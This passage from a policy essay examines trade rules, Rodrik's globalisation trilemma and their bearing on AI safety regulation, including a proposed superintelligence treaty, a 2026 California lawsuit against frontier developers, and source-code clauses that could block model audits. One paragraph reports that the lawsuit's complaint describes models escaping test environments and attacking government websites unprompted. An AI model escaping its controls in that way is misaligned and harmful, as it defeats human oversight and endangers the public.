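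But the harm to particular people looks worse than it did in 2013. In a 2025 paper, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two co-authors tracked individual workers up to 2019. Total employment in the hardest-hit areas had recovered, but mainly because young people and immigrants took their first jobs there, often in low-paid services. Few of the former factory workers had moved into the new jobs.

Trade rules were partly responsible for the China shock, the loss of American manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports. American tariffs on Chinese goods hardly changed when China joined the WTO in 2001, but until then Congress could have let them rise sharply in any year. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that manufacturing jobs fell most in the industries where the potential tariff increase had been largest. Governments could have done much more to help the people who lost out, so the China shock is as much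 evidence against American social policy as against trade.

### The fall in extreme poverty

Jagdish Bhagwati, an economist at Columbia University, answered the movements in *In Defense of Globalization* (2004). He argued that trade makes economies grow and that growth reduces poverty. He blamed the weak pay of unskilled workers in rich countries more on technology than on imports from poor countries. Later research on the China shock makes it hard to share his confidence about those workers.

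His argument about poverty was better supported. The number of people living on less than $3.00 a day at 2021 prices, the World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty, fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to about 800 million in 2025, while the world's population grew by nearly three billion. Someone who gives equal weight to people everywhere will find it hard to give up this economic growth to save two million American jobs.

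It is harder to say how much of the fall came from trade rules. China accounts for the largest share, and both sides can cite it as evidence. Its factories depended on open markets abroad, which counts against Bello's idea of producing mainly for local people. But the Chinese government also controlled the flow of money across its borders, directed bank loans to favoured firms and required many foreign companies to take local partners, which the MAI would have banned. In sub-Saharan Africa, where many countries had opened their markets under pressure from lenders, the number of extremely poor people rose.

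Bhagwati defended globalisation but agreed with some of the campaigners' criticisms. He warned against letting short-term capital move freely, and he thought patents did not belong in the WTO because they mostly transfer money from poor countries to rich ones. The poverty figures are therefore good evidence for trade in goods, but much weaker evidence for everything negotiators have since added to trade agreements.

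### Digital colonialism

Some critics think technology companies now have the kind of power over poorer countries that colonial governments once had. Michael Kwet, in a 2019 article on "digital colonialism", compared American firms' control of software, hardware and networks to colonial powers' control of railways and ports. Local people can use the system, but foreigners own it, collect the data and keep most of the profit.

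AI has given these movements a further complaint, about labour. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could build a filter to make ChatGPT safer for its customers. The work harmed some of the workers.

The WTO's moratorium on digital customs duties has lapsed, but the new e-commerce agreement contains a lasting ban on them. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives warns that the agreement defines electronic transmissions so vaguely that its members may be giving up the power to tax AI services at the border. They could change this only by consensus.

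The comparison with colonialism is useful but overdone. In 2016 India's telecoms regulator stopped Facebook from offering Indians free access to a small selection of websites, including Facebook itself, which a colony could not have done. But India had over a billion potential customers, so Facebook had a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. The comparison fits better for a country that a foreign company could leave without losing much.

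A strict AI treaty could deepen concerns about digital colonialism. MIRI's proposed treaty against superintelligence would at first put only the United States and China on its executive council, and countries with hardly any AI chips would need permission to catch up. MIRI can answer that these countries would keep access to existing AI and that nobody, including the Americans, would be allowed to race ahead. The arrangement is fairer than it first looks, but the countries that caused the problem would still be in charge of managing it.

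### Who benefits from safety rules

Small companies may find safety rules harder to afford than large ones do. If tests cost $20 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it on them, while one with $20 million in revenue spends all of it. A large company might therefore support strict rules partly because they keep rivals out.

Governments can avoid much of this by applying the strictest rules only to the largest developers. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* defends this approach, arguing that governments cannot prevent monopolies if they must treat the largest firms like everyone else. It reports that industry groups want the North American trade agreement to forbid stricter rules for dominant platforms, and that the technology lobby group CCIA wants to stop governments from demanding information about AI model weights before a product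 goes on sale. If the lobbyists succeed, trade rules could block the safety rules least likely to favour big companies.

### The lawsuit against AI developers

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They argue that state law already forbids what the companies are doing, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). California bans unfair business practices, and the nonprofits say these include creating a public nuisance, which means harming public health or people's enjoyment of their surroundings.

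The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own words. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. The complaint also describes models that escaped from test environments and attacked government websites without human direction. The plaintiffs say they have been harmed themselves because the threat from AI has forced them to divert money and staff from other work.

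Public Citizen had already called in 2023 for a pause on generative AI until the government introduced meaningful safeguards, Common Dreams reported. The new suit focuses more on catastrophe, including the permanent loss of human control. Public Citizen extended the movements' old argument about self-government to all of humanity when it told supporters, in a message that Sommer (2026) reposted, that a halt would protect "humankind's ability to decide for itself how this technology shapes our future".

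The alliance behind the suit is as mixed as the one against the MAI. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who helped organise the conservative Tea Party protests, launched another plaintiff, the Alliance for Secure AI, in 2025. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator who voted against NAFTA, has also called for federal intervention because advanced AI "could escape our control", according to Common Dreams.

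The suit is in some tension with Public Citizen's case against the WTO. The group used to complain that trade panels overruled elected governments, and it now wants a judge to halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to regulate. But California's legislators passed the law in question and can amend it if they dislike the result, whereas no single country's legislature can amend a WTO agreement.

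A more serious problem is that the order would bind five American companies but leave Chinese developers free to catch up, which MIRI thought might take only months. Florida and eight other states have brought separate cases against OpenAI. According to Claims Journal, the company told Florida that it wanted rules for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right that stopping some developers does little about the rest. A court order might still be worth having if it pushed the US government to negotiate with China.

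### Would these critics support global safety rules?

The movements have backed strict global rules on technology before. The Third World Network campaigned for the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms, which governments adopted in January 2000, less than two months after Seattle. The protocol requires exporters to get a country's consent before they first ship it modified seeds for planting, and it lets the country refuse even if the science is uncertain. Later that year, parties to the UN biodiversity convention recommended that governments not approve seeds engineered to produce sterile plants. La Via Campesina helped defend this moratorium when some governments tried to weaken it in 2006.

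So these critics do not oppose all global safety rules. But the Cartagena Protocol gives each country more power to refuse a product, while an AI treaty would have to stop some countries from doing certain things within their own borders. The moratorium on sterile seeds is the closer precedent for such a treaty, but it was easy for small farmers to support because they had nothing to gain from the technology, whereas poorer countries hope to gain from AI.

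The movements would probably divide over an AI treaty much as they did over the WTO. Public Citizen wants enforceable standards and might accept an international body that was open to the public and independent of the companies. Bello distrusts central institutions and would probably prefer many regional agreements, but these would protect people poorly if one careless developer could endanger everyone. Nearly all of these groups would object to a deal that American and Chinese officials negotiated in private with advice from the leading AI companies. Some might oppose it even if it made the world safer, and they would then have to explain how long people should wait for a fairer one.

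## The case for limited globalisation

Dani Rodrik agrees with the anti-globalisation campaigners that trade rules reach too far into domestic law. But he expects most countries to stay open to trade without such rules, because trade makes them richer. He would let governments tax, subsidise and regulate largely as they like, and keep global rules for a short list of problems that countries cannot solve alone.

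### Why only two of the three goals fit together

Rodrik modelled his trilemma on a standard result in economics: a government cannot fix its exchange rate, let money move freely across its borders and set its own interest rates all at once. He set out a political version in *How Far Will International Economic Integration Go?* (2000), with three goals:

- **Deep integration:** borders no longer get in the way of trade in goods, services or capital.
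- **The nation-state:** each territory has independent powers to make and administer its own laws.
- **Mass politics:** everyone can vote, people organise politically, and institutions respond to them.

In *The impossibility theorem that beguiles the Left*, the economist Bill Mitchell quotes a 2007 version in which Rodrik says countries can never achieve all three goals "simultaneously and in full".

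The argument begins with the cost of trading between places with different laws. A court may refuse to enforce a contract with a foreigner, and a product that is legal in one country may need changes before it can be sold in another. In *Feasible Globalizations* (2002), Rodrik cites an estimate that two Canadian provinces traded 20 times as much with each other as a province did with an equally distant American state. Later studies found a smaller but still large gap.

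Suppose a country allows half as much lead in toys as its trading partners do. A foreign company that sells 100,000 toys there each year has to spend $200,000 on separate materials and tests, or $2 a toy. To the company, the law is much like a $2 tariff. The country could deal with this cost in three ways:

1. It could adopt its partners' weaker limit. It would still make its own laws and trade would be easier, but voters who wanted safer toys could not have them.
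2. It could let a world legislature set one limit for everyone. Trade would be easy and people would still vote on the limit, but the country would no longer decide for itself.
3. It could keep the stricter limit. Voters would get the law they wanted, and toys would cost more.

Full integration would require countries to remove every costly difference in their laws, including laws on banks, taxes and working hours. This would cause no conflict if voters everywhere wanted the same limits, but they are unlikely to agree on all of them.

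### The gold standard, world government and Bretton Woods

Each pair of goals matches an arrangement that governments have tried or that Rodrik has imagined.

| Goals a country keeps | Goal it gives up | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Deep integration and the nation-state | Mass politics | The "golden straitjacket" |
| Deep integration and mass politics | The nation-state | Global federalism |
| The nation-state and mass politics | Deep integration | The Bretton Woods compromise |

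The journalist Thomas Friedman coined the term "golden straitjacket" for the policies that please international investors, such as low taxes and small government. He wrote that a country that adopts them grows richer but that its political choices shrink to "Pepsi or Coke".

Rodrik's historical example is the gold standard, which lasted for about 50 years before the First World War. His 2019 article *Globalization's Wrong Turn* describes its rules: a government had to fix its currency's value in gold, let money cross its borders and repay its foreign debts, however much this hurt people at home. Britain went back to gold in 1925. After the crash of 1929, British businesses and workers wanted lower interest rates, which would have sent money abroad, and in 1931 the government chose to abandon gold.

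Argentina had a similar experience in 2001. To keep paying foreign creditors, its government broke its promises to pensioners, public employees and bank depositors. Riots just before Christmas forced the president and the economy minister to resign. Rodrik concludes that democracies eventually throw off the straitjacket, although two crises are too few to show that they always will.

Global federalism would extend the American federal system to the whole world. National governments would survive with much less power, as American states do, and an elected world government would regulate the world market. In 2000 Rodrik said he liked this outcome best and bet that something like it would emerge within about a century, but two years later he called it "pie in the sky".

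That left the Bretton Woods compromise, named after the American resort where the Allies designed the post-war monetary system in 1944. Governments kept controls on the movement of money and could adjust their exchange rates. GATT cut tariffs on manufactured goods but largely left out farming, textiles and the policies of poorer countries. When clothing imports surged in the early 1970s, rich countries negotiated new quotas.

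Trade still boomed, with exports rising from less than 5% of world output in 1945 to 16% in 1981. Rodrik says that trade grew faster relative to output in that period than it has since 1990. The figures overstate the success of Bretton Woods, because war had wrecked much of world trade by 1945 and some recovery was likely under almost any rules. The clothing quotas also put factory workers in poor countries out of work. But the period shows that trade can flourish without rules that reach deep into domestic law.

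Rodrik wants to revive the principle that a country opens its economy only as far as its own politics can bear, but he does not want to bring back fixed exchange rates or high tariffs.

### A trade-off or a trilemma?

Critics have attacked each of the three goals. Crooked Timber's *Rodrik's trilemma and the OBR* points out that a country could hold regular elections, keep its legal sovereignty and still be open to the world economy. This is a good objection to loose versions of the trilemma, but it is weaker against the version from 2000, in which institutions must also respond to what organised voters want. The review of Rodrik's 2011 book in Issues in Science and Technology complained that sovereignty and democracy come in degrees, which Rodrik never explores.

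The economist Thomas Palley (2021), in *National Policy Space*, develops this into a full alternative. He thinks countries choose how much to integrate, in which areas and on what terms, so they usually face a trade-off between integration and policy space, though some do not. For example, letting money leave a country freely reduces the options of a party that wants higher wages, but a party that wants higher profits may welcome it.

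Much like Krasner, Palley separates the right to make laws (formal sovereignty) from practical control (effective sovereignty). A country may have the right to tax companies at 30% but be unable to do so because they would move abroad. If it agreed on a minimum tax with other countries, it would lose some formal sovereignty but gain effective sovereignty. Staying out of the world economy might not help the country much, because integration among other countries can still reduce its options.

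Palley thinks Rodrik's triangle leaves out an important possibility, that national governments could negotiate deep integration with high labour and environmental standards. In the toy example, every country would adopt the stricter limit. Parents in the first country would be happy, but voters elsewhere who preferred cheaper toys would lose their say, and no country could later change the limit alone. This option may well be better than the golden straitjacket, but it does not give every country all three goals in full.

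Another objection, raised by the journalist Martin Sandbu, is that integration limits dictatorships too. Rodrik responded in a post that Equitable Growth's *Must-read* excerpts. Palley agrees with Sandbu and concludes that integration conflicts with any government's freedom to set policy. But a dictator can more easily make people accept the resulting hardship. Argentina's government fell partly because its citizens could organise and protest. Integration therefore limits both kinds of government, but it causes an extra problem in a democracy, where the people who suffer the hardship are supposed to have a say.

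Attempts to measure the three goals have given mixed results. Researchers for RIETI, a Japanese institute, built an index of each goal for 1975 to 2016. In developing countries they found a trade-off among all three, as the trilemma predicts. In industrialised countries they found one only between globalisation and sovereignty. This may be because most rich countries were stable democracies throughout, so their democracy scores changed little.

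Palley is right about the choices governments usually face. No country has ever had complete integration, and Rodrik himself said in 2000 that the world was somewhere between his three arrangements. The trilemma explains why governments should not aim for complete integration, but they cannot use it to judge whether a particular trade rule is worth having.

### Could democracy move to a higher level?

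Global federalists accept the trilemma and would give up the nation-state. Real Progress in English's *Global Federalism as Part of the Resistance* (2026) disputes Rodrik's view that national and local experiments, not new forms of global governance, will defeat the far right. Kemal Derviş, a former Turkish economy minister, takes a middle position in Project Syndicate's *Democracy Beyond the Nation-State*. He thinks the trilemma is less restrictive once people can govern themselves at levels above the nation-state and especially below it.

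Rodrik once made a good case for federalism himself. He predicted that unions and environmentalists, who would want worldwide standards, would ally with large companies, which would want a single set of rules. Elections would keep the new authorities accountable.

The European Union is the best test so far. Its 27 members share a market, many laws and an elected parliament. But Bibow (2026), in *Globalization—Quo Vadis?*, notes that they have struggled to organise democratic politics at the European level, and that the 21 members that use the euro have no common treasury to support it. A world federation would have to unite countries that differ far more in wealth and political traditions. A country of eight million people would have only about 0.1% of the world's voters. Federalists can answer that each citizen would count equally, but that may not reassure people who think of themselves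 as a nation.

None of this rules out a treaty on one subject. Governments can agree to inspect laboratories without first creating a world parliament.

### When global rules are justified

Rodrik (2020) argues in *Putting Global Governance in Its Place* that harm to other countries is not enough to justify a global rule, because almost every law affects foreigners. If a country lowers its speed limit, its drivers burn less petrol and oil exporters earn less, yet nobody thinks the exporters should have a vote on the limit. Rodrik accepts two main justifications for global rules.

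One case for global rules is a global public good, such as a stable climate. Suppose a country can prevent $100 of climate damage by spending $10, but only 2% of that damage would fall on its own people. It would gain $2 for its $10, so it will probably do nothing unless others agree to act too.

The other is a "beggar-thy-neighbour" policy, which benefits a country only because it harms others, and leaves the world as a whole worse off. In the tariff game, country A gained $6 million entirely because B had to sell more cheaply, and B lost $10 million. Rodrik's other examples are cartels, artificially cheap currencies and tax havens that attract profits on paper but not real investment. He thinks such policies are rare.

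Most bad policies mainly hurt the country that adopts them. If better bank rules would cost a country $10 and prevent $100 of damage, $60 of it at home, the country would gain $50 by adopting them even without a treaty. Rodrik counts the lax American regulation that preceded the 2008 financial crisis among these mainly domestic mistakes. The crisis hurt people around the world, but he says American regulators mainly needed "a better sense of the national interest". He sees bans on genetically modified crops and subsidies the same way. Governments may be wrong about them, but he doubts that international officials would judge better, and voters could not remove those officials.

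For policies like these, Rodrik would limit global rules to procedure. A government might have to publish its reasons, consult people and consider the scientific evidence, but it could then decide for itself.

The test is less clear than it looks, partly because it can be hard to tell what a government intends, as Stiglitz and Rodrik (2024) admit in *Rethinking Global Governance*. A central bank may cut interest rates to create jobs at home, but this can also weaken its currency and take jobs from other countries. They also note that domestic law regulates harmful acts whatever the motive, and that people who burn coal don't intend to change the climate. They would ideally hold very large economies to a stricter standard because those economies' mistakes do so much damage abroad. This change is sensible, but it adds to the list of exceptions.

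### Four ways to handle a dispute

In *How to construct a new global order* (2024), Rodrik and Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, turn these ideas into a scheme for rivals that do not trust each other. Governments would first agree only that there are four kinds of policy, and could then argue about which policies belong to each kind.

| Category | What governments do | Examples |
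|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited acts** | Nobody may do them | Conquest, beggar-thy-neighbour policies |
| **Negotiated adjustments** | Each side changes something in return for a concession | Tariff cuts, arms control |
| **Independent action** | Each country decides for itself | Speed limits, product safety |
| **Multilateral action** | All the affected countries work together | Climate change, nuclear non-proliferation |

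Independent action has to be "well-calibrated", meaning it should reduce a harm without trying to punish or weaken another country. For example, to protect its own children, a government may ban toys that contain too much lead, but it may not use the ban to make other countries change their lead limits.

Britain's treatment of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, shows how negotiated adjustment can work. From 2010 a centre examined the company's products for security flaws. Its oversight board, which came to include British officials and a Huawei representative, published its findings. Huawei could keep selling in Britain, and the government learned about the risks. In 2020 the government banned the company from its 5G network anyway, a decision Rodrik and Walt attribute mainly to American pressure.

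Rodrik and Walt's most controversial judgment is that American export controls on advanced chips are a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, because the Biden administration wanted to keep China as far behind as possible. The administration said its controls were narrow and protected national security. The dispute exposes a weakness in Rodrik and Walt's scheme. A policy that helps one country only by hurting another looks suspicious in trade, where both sides can gain, but in a military rivalry a country may be safer because its enemy is weaker. Rodrik and Walt accept that rivals will spy on each other and do research to stay ahead, but it is hard to say why a country may legitimately try to win by advancing faster but not by slowing its rival down. One possible answer is that export controls also hurt customers in other countries.

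Rodrik and Walt offer little enforcement beyond damage to a country's reputation and retaliation by other states. The United States kept its chip controls, although Rodrik and Walt argue that even it felt obliged to justify them.

### *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World*

In his 2025 book, *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World*, Rodrik asks how governments can rebuild the middle class, reduce global poverty and limit climate change at the same time. Bibow explains that these aims often conflict. For example, American and European subsidies for green industry can favour local producers and shut out poorer countries.

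Rodrik's remedy is "productivism", a form of industrial policy focused on services. He thinks factories now employ too few people to create a large middle class, so governments should help firms create better jobs in areas such as care and retail, and adjust their programmes as they learn what works. Since people mostly use these services where they live, the programmes should cause fewer trade disputes.

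He also argues that countries have made progress on climate change without a strong global agreement. China and others subsidised clean energy for their own reasons, and it became cheap enough for everyone to want. But this approach may not work for weakest-link problems, such as containing dangerous pathogens.

Foreign Policy In Focus' *Dani Rodrik on the Post-Neoliberal World* finds little new in the book's criticism of globalisation but calls it a useful summary. CEME's *‘Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World’ by Dani Rodrik* objects that his remedies would almost require the rule by experts he wants to avoid. The objection has some force, because officials would have to choose which firms to help.

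Rodrik summed up his view of international rules in a December 2025 talk, *Globalization*, saying that countries should have the right to protect their own standards, "but not to impose those standards on other countries".

### Applying the test to AI and engineered biology

Rodrik and his co-authors have discussed internet restrictions, privacy, industrial espionage and pandemics. The other two verdicts in this table follow from their principles.

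| Issue | Does it need global rules? | Most likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost to AI | Mostly not | Independent action |
| Limits on AI content | Mostly not | Independent action |
| Privacy | Mostly not | Independent action |
| Theft of AI models | Sometimes | Negotiated adjustment |
| Engineered pathogens | Yes | Multilateral action |
| Loss of control over AI | Disputed | Multilateral or independent action |

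**Jobs.** A government that lets companies replace workers with AI can tax the profits and retrain the workers, and its own voters can judge the result. The policy may also hurt foreigners, since workers in the Philippines could lose their jobs if American companies replaced call centres with chatbots. But the companies would save money even if no Filipino lost anything, so allowing the replacement is not a beggar-thy-neighbour policy.

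The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks leaving the matter to each country would neglect the people most at risk. He argues, in a chapter that Bibow reviews, that workers in rich countries and citizens of poor ones could suffer most of the harm from AI, and that neither group has any power over its development. He wants "multipolar" governance to give them a voice. Rodrik's test is weak here because it applies to what each government does, while a few companies decide what kind of AI everyone gets. Still, voters would disagree over a treaty specifying how countries must protect workers, as they do over any other labour law.

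**Content.** Rodrik says "national Internet walls" are neither a global public good nor a beggar-thy-neighbour policy. By the same reasoning, each country could decide whether a chatbot may insult its king or deny a genocide. Propaganda that one government aims at another country's voters is different, because its purpose is to cause harm abroad.

Under the test, countries may choose policies that harm their own people rather than foreigners, because Rodrik assumes those people can object. In a dictatorship, censorship stops them from objecting. Rodrik and Walt would allow targeted sanctions for serious human rights abuses, but they would not make every country adopt the same speech laws.

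**Privacy.** Stiglitz and Rodrik expect countries to weigh privacy, convenience and innovation differently when they regulate AI. They worry less about these differences than about digital trade agreements, which they say large technology companies use to restrict privacy and competition laws. On this view, Malaysia should be free to inspect American AI models before they go on sale, just as it could test toys for lead. If exporters suspected protectionism, Malaysia would have to explain its reasons but could still inspect the models.

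**Model theft.** If Chinese hackers copied the weights of an American model, the developer would still have its own copy. The hackers would benefit even if the developer lost no customers, so the theft does not quite fit the definition of a beggar-thy-neighbour policy. Rodrik has called intellectual property theft "a time-honored practice" because the young United States copied English technology. But he also wants China to limit its cyber-espionage, and he and Walt suggest that the United States and China could negotiate limits on cyberattacks. Americans who see theft as plainly illegitimate would prefer to prohibit it. The case for a wider agreement is strongest if the stolen model could help people make weapons, because then the victims could be anywhere.

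**Engineered pathogens.** A country with 1% of the world's people might suffer only about 1% of the deaths from a pandemic that began in one of its laboratories, so it has much less reason to be careful than the world would want. Stiglitz and Rodrik list pandemics among the few problems that require global cooperation. They would also automatically suspend patents on medicines during a pandemic, relaxing a trade rule to make people safer. The remaining dispute is over how far cooperation should go. Rodrik and Walt mention sharing information and developing vaccines, which intrude on sovereignty much less than foreign inspectors would.

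One could compare losing control of AI to a banking crisis. If an American company lost control of a powerful model, Americans would probably be among the first victims, so their government should want strict rules even without a treaty. One could also compare it to climate change, which Rodrik calls "an existential problem for the world" in Diplomatic Courier's *National Sovereignty's Silver Lining*.

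Which comparison is better depends partly on what safety costs. Suppose extra tests would prevent an expected loss of $100 billion worldwide, including $25 billion in the United States. The American government would have good reason to require the tests if they cost $20 billion, but not if they cost $50 billion, even though the world would still benefit. Competition with China makes such a gap between American and global interests more likely, because the United States would also lose by falling behind.

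The comparison with banks also fails if the disaster is permanent. American regulators could learn from the 2008 crisis and write better rules, which would be impossible after human extinction. Rodrik's point about national failure still matters, because a government that thinks the danger is imaginary is unlikely to sign a treaty or enforce one it has inherited. A treaty would help most if American and Chinese leaders already believed in the danger but each feared that the other would use a pause to get ahead. They could then follow Rodrik's principles by agreeing to limit the riskiest training runs while leaving every country free to decide how its schools, courts and employers use AI.

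## Do trade commitments stop governments from regulating technology?

Trade rulings have led some governments to repeal laws, while others have lost a case and kept the law for decades. Much of the difference comes from how badly the winning country could hurt the loser's exporters.

### Laws that lost

In 1989 the European Community, later the EU, banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which it also forbade its own farmers to use. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban in 1998 because it was not based on a proper risk assessment. The EU's studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer but did not examine the small residues that remain in meat. The EU kept the ban, and in 1999 the United States put 100% duties on about $117 million of European exports a year. The EU paid for more research and passed a new version of the law in 2003. It later settled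 with the United States by importing more hormone-free beef, and the ban is still in force.

The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between 1999 and 2003, then resumed approvals in 2004. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delay", and that six member states had banned approved crops without adequate risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops for reasons other than safety, and more than half did.

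A halt on new AI models would resemble that moratorium, but the WTO's agreement on food safety would not apply to it. A model that people use over the internet is probably a service, and WTO members have committed to less on services than on goods.

The United States gave way more completely over meat labels. From 2009 American shops had to label beef and pork with the animal's country of origin. In 2012 the Appellate Body accepted that informing shoppers was a legitimate aim, but it still ruled against the United States. Meat-packers had to track every animal, which was cheapest if they bought only American ones, and much of the information they recorded never reached the label. The US government responded with more detailed labels and lost again. In December 2015 arbitrators allowed Canada and Mexico to retaliate by about $1 billion a year, and eleven days later Congress repealed the requirement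 for beef and pork. Meat-packers had always opposed the labels, and the ruling strengthened their existing campaign.

Mexico also withdrew its ban on genetically modified corn in tortillas after a panel under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) ruled in December 2024 that the ban was not based on a proper risk assessment. Mexico did so within two months, but then wrote a ban on planting such corn into its constitution.

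Small countries have less success against large ones. Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that stopped its companies from offering online betting to Americans. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the laws protected public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to American firms taking bets on horse races. The United States never complied with the ruling. Antigua won the right to suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year, but has not used it.

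### Laws that survived

The United States banned shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles from drowning in nets. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that protecting turtles could justify a ban, but it faulted the United States for giving Asian countries less time and help to adapt than Caribbean ones, and for insisting on its own method. The US government kept the law, accepted other methods that worked equally well and offered to negotiate. Malaysia challenged it again and lost in 2001.

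Australia won outright in the dispute over its law requiring cigarettes to be sold in drab packs without logos. A WTO panel upheld the law in 2018, and the Appellate Body agreed in 2020. The complaining countries had not shown that an alternative, such as higher taxes, would reduce smoking as much with less harm to trade.

The judges in these cases mostly objected to uneven treatment of foreigners or missing evidence, and they let governments aim for a high level of protection. A government that wanted to regulate frontier AI could fairly easily treat all developers alike. It would find it harder to supply evidence, because nobody has yet measured the chance of a catastrophe well.

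### Two successes in 48 attempts

Public Citizen's *Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2025) counts only two successes in 48 attempts to use the general exceptions in the WTO's main agreements on goods and services. EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, cites the same count as evidence that the exceptions are too weak to protect laws on AI.

The count, though alarming, is a poor measure of how many laws trade rules threaten. WTO members have notified one another of tens of thousands of product regulations since 1995, and very few led to a formal case. Governments tend to challenge the laws they expect to beat. The count of successes also omits victories like Australia's, because a government needs an exception only if its law breaks a rule.

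Some of the failures required little change from the regulating government. The EU's ban on seal products failed in 2014 because an exemption for Inuit hunters favoured those in Greenland over those in Canada. The EU changed the exemption and kept the ban. The American shrimp law failed in a similar way in 1998. It would be more useful to count how often a government had to give up the protection it wanted. Public Citizen's figure still shows that a government should not rely on the exceptions if it can write a law that doesn't need them.

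### Regulatory chill

A government may also drop or weaken a law because it fears retaliation or a trade or investment claim. Critics call this regulatory chill. It is hard to prove because a law that nobody proposed leaves little evidence, and ministers can blame a treaty for a decision they wanted to make anyway.

How much a trade commitment deters regulation depends heavily on the type of claim it allows. Suppose an AI law would do $40 million of good, and government lawyers see a 10% chance of losing a case over it. If a foreign investor could win $500 million in damages, the expected cost of $50 million would exceed the law's benefit, and ministers might drop a law they could probably defend. A WTO case is less of a deterrent, because the winner can normally retaliate only if the loser refuses to comply. The government could pass the law, wait for the ruling and repeal the law if it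 lost, at the cost of some legal fees.

The tobacco company Philip Morris sued Australia over plain packaging under Australia's investment treaty with Hong Kong. The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2015 because the company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary when it already expected the dispute. Australia spent more than A$20 million on its defence and recovered part of that. New Zealand's government announced in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of the cases against Australia before introducing plain packs, which did not become compulsory there until 2018. This is good evidence that the cases delayed New Zealand's law, but Britain and Ireland passed similar laws in 2015 without waiting for the WTO's ruling on Australia's.

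The Swedish energy company Vattenfall claimed €1.4 billion from Germany under an investment treaty over strict limits on a coal plant's use of river water. The city of Hamburg loosened the limits in a settlement. But Vattenfall had also sued in a German court, so the treaty may not have been decisive.

An AI developer with a data centre abroad could perhaps bring a similar claim if new rules made the investment worthless. Its chances of winning would depend on the treaty, and the government would find it easier to defend a rule that applied to every developer than one aimed at a single company.

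### Source-code clauses

Newer trade agreements go beyond the WTO's rules by forbidding governments from demanding source code. Irion (2022) explains in *Algorithms Off-limits?* that negotiators wanted to stop forced technology transfer, in which a government makes a foreign company hand over valuable technology in return for market access. American and European officials have long accused China of this practice.

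But nobody accuses the EU, Japan, Britain or the United States of forcing companies to hand over technology, and they have put the clauses in agreements with one another. Irion thinks they want to set a standard that they can later press on other countries. Jones, Collins and colleagues pointed out to a committee of Britain's House of Lords that the governments that do force companies to hand over technology have not signed treaties with these clauses. Defenders of the clauses can reply that China has applied to join the trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP) and would have to accept its clause.

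Irion reproduces the three texts that this table compares.

| | CPTPP | USMCA | EU–UK agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it protects** | Source code of mass-market software, except in critical infrastructure | Source code of any software, and algorithms expressed in it | Source code of any software |
| **What it forbids** | Demanding access as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | The same | Demanding access at all |
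| **Main exceptions in the clause** | Patent disputes and commercial contracts; governments may require changes to the code | Regulators and courts, for a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination or case | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the public online |

Public Citizen considers the USMCA's source code clause stricter than the CPTPP's, partly because the USMCA leaves out the power to require changes to the code. That overstates the clause's reach, since it forbids only demands for access. For a popular chatbot, the CPTPP clause looks stricter because it has no exception for a regulator who needs to read the code.

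More recent agreements vary. Britain's agreement with Ukraine lets approved testing bodies as well as regulators see source code, and does not require the investigation to be "specific". Jones, Collins and colleagues call this significant progress but warn that consumer groups and workers' representatives would still have no right of access. The EU's agreement with India has narrow exceptions that mostly apply after something has gone wrong, according to Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance*. EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings* raises similar concerns about the EU's agreement with Singapore.

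Technology companies answer that source code holds some of their most valuable secrets, and that every extra copy gives rivals and hackers another chance to steal it. They also say regulators can learn what they need by testing how a product behaves. Both points have some force for AI, because the code used to train a model reveals little about what the model will do. But copyright and trade secrets law already protect source code, and tests of behaviour can miss problems that examining a system's inner workings would reveal. Jones and colleagues warn against writing such clauses into more treaties while nobody knows what an effective audit of a complex AI system will require.

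### An audit before release

Suppose Canada bars companies from offering a frontier model until a government institute has examined its training software and weights. An American developer refuses the examination, and the US government complains under USMCA. The outcome would be uncertain because no trade panel is known to have interpreted a source-code clause.

Canada has made access a condition of sale, so the clause clearly covers the training software, which programmers wrote in an ordinary programming language.

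The weights are harder to classify. USMCA does not define source code. Irion argues that the term can include machine-generated code, and Jones, Collins and colleagues think a panel might reasonably extend it to machine learning models and even training data. But weights are numbers produced by training, and nobody writes or reads them as instructions. USMCA also defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" and protects only algorithms expressed in source code. Canada therefore has the better argument, which is that weights fall outside the clause. CCIA has asked for USMCA to limit demands for information about weights, which suggests that the industry is not sure the present text does so.

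Irion also thinks the clause covers application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send a model questions and receive answers, because programmers write APIs in source code too. This is less convincing if Canadian testers only want to use an API, since they could question the model without seeing any of its code. The argument would be stronger for an order to publish the API's own code.

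Canada would next argue that each audit is a "specific investigation, inspection, examination", because it concerns one named model and the words do not require suspicion of wrongdoing. The United States would answer that every inspection concerns a particular product, so "specific" would mean nothing if it covered routine checks on all of them. Irion reads the exception as limited to individual cases after a product is in use. Public Citizen objects that regulators may need the code before they can find grounds for an investigation.

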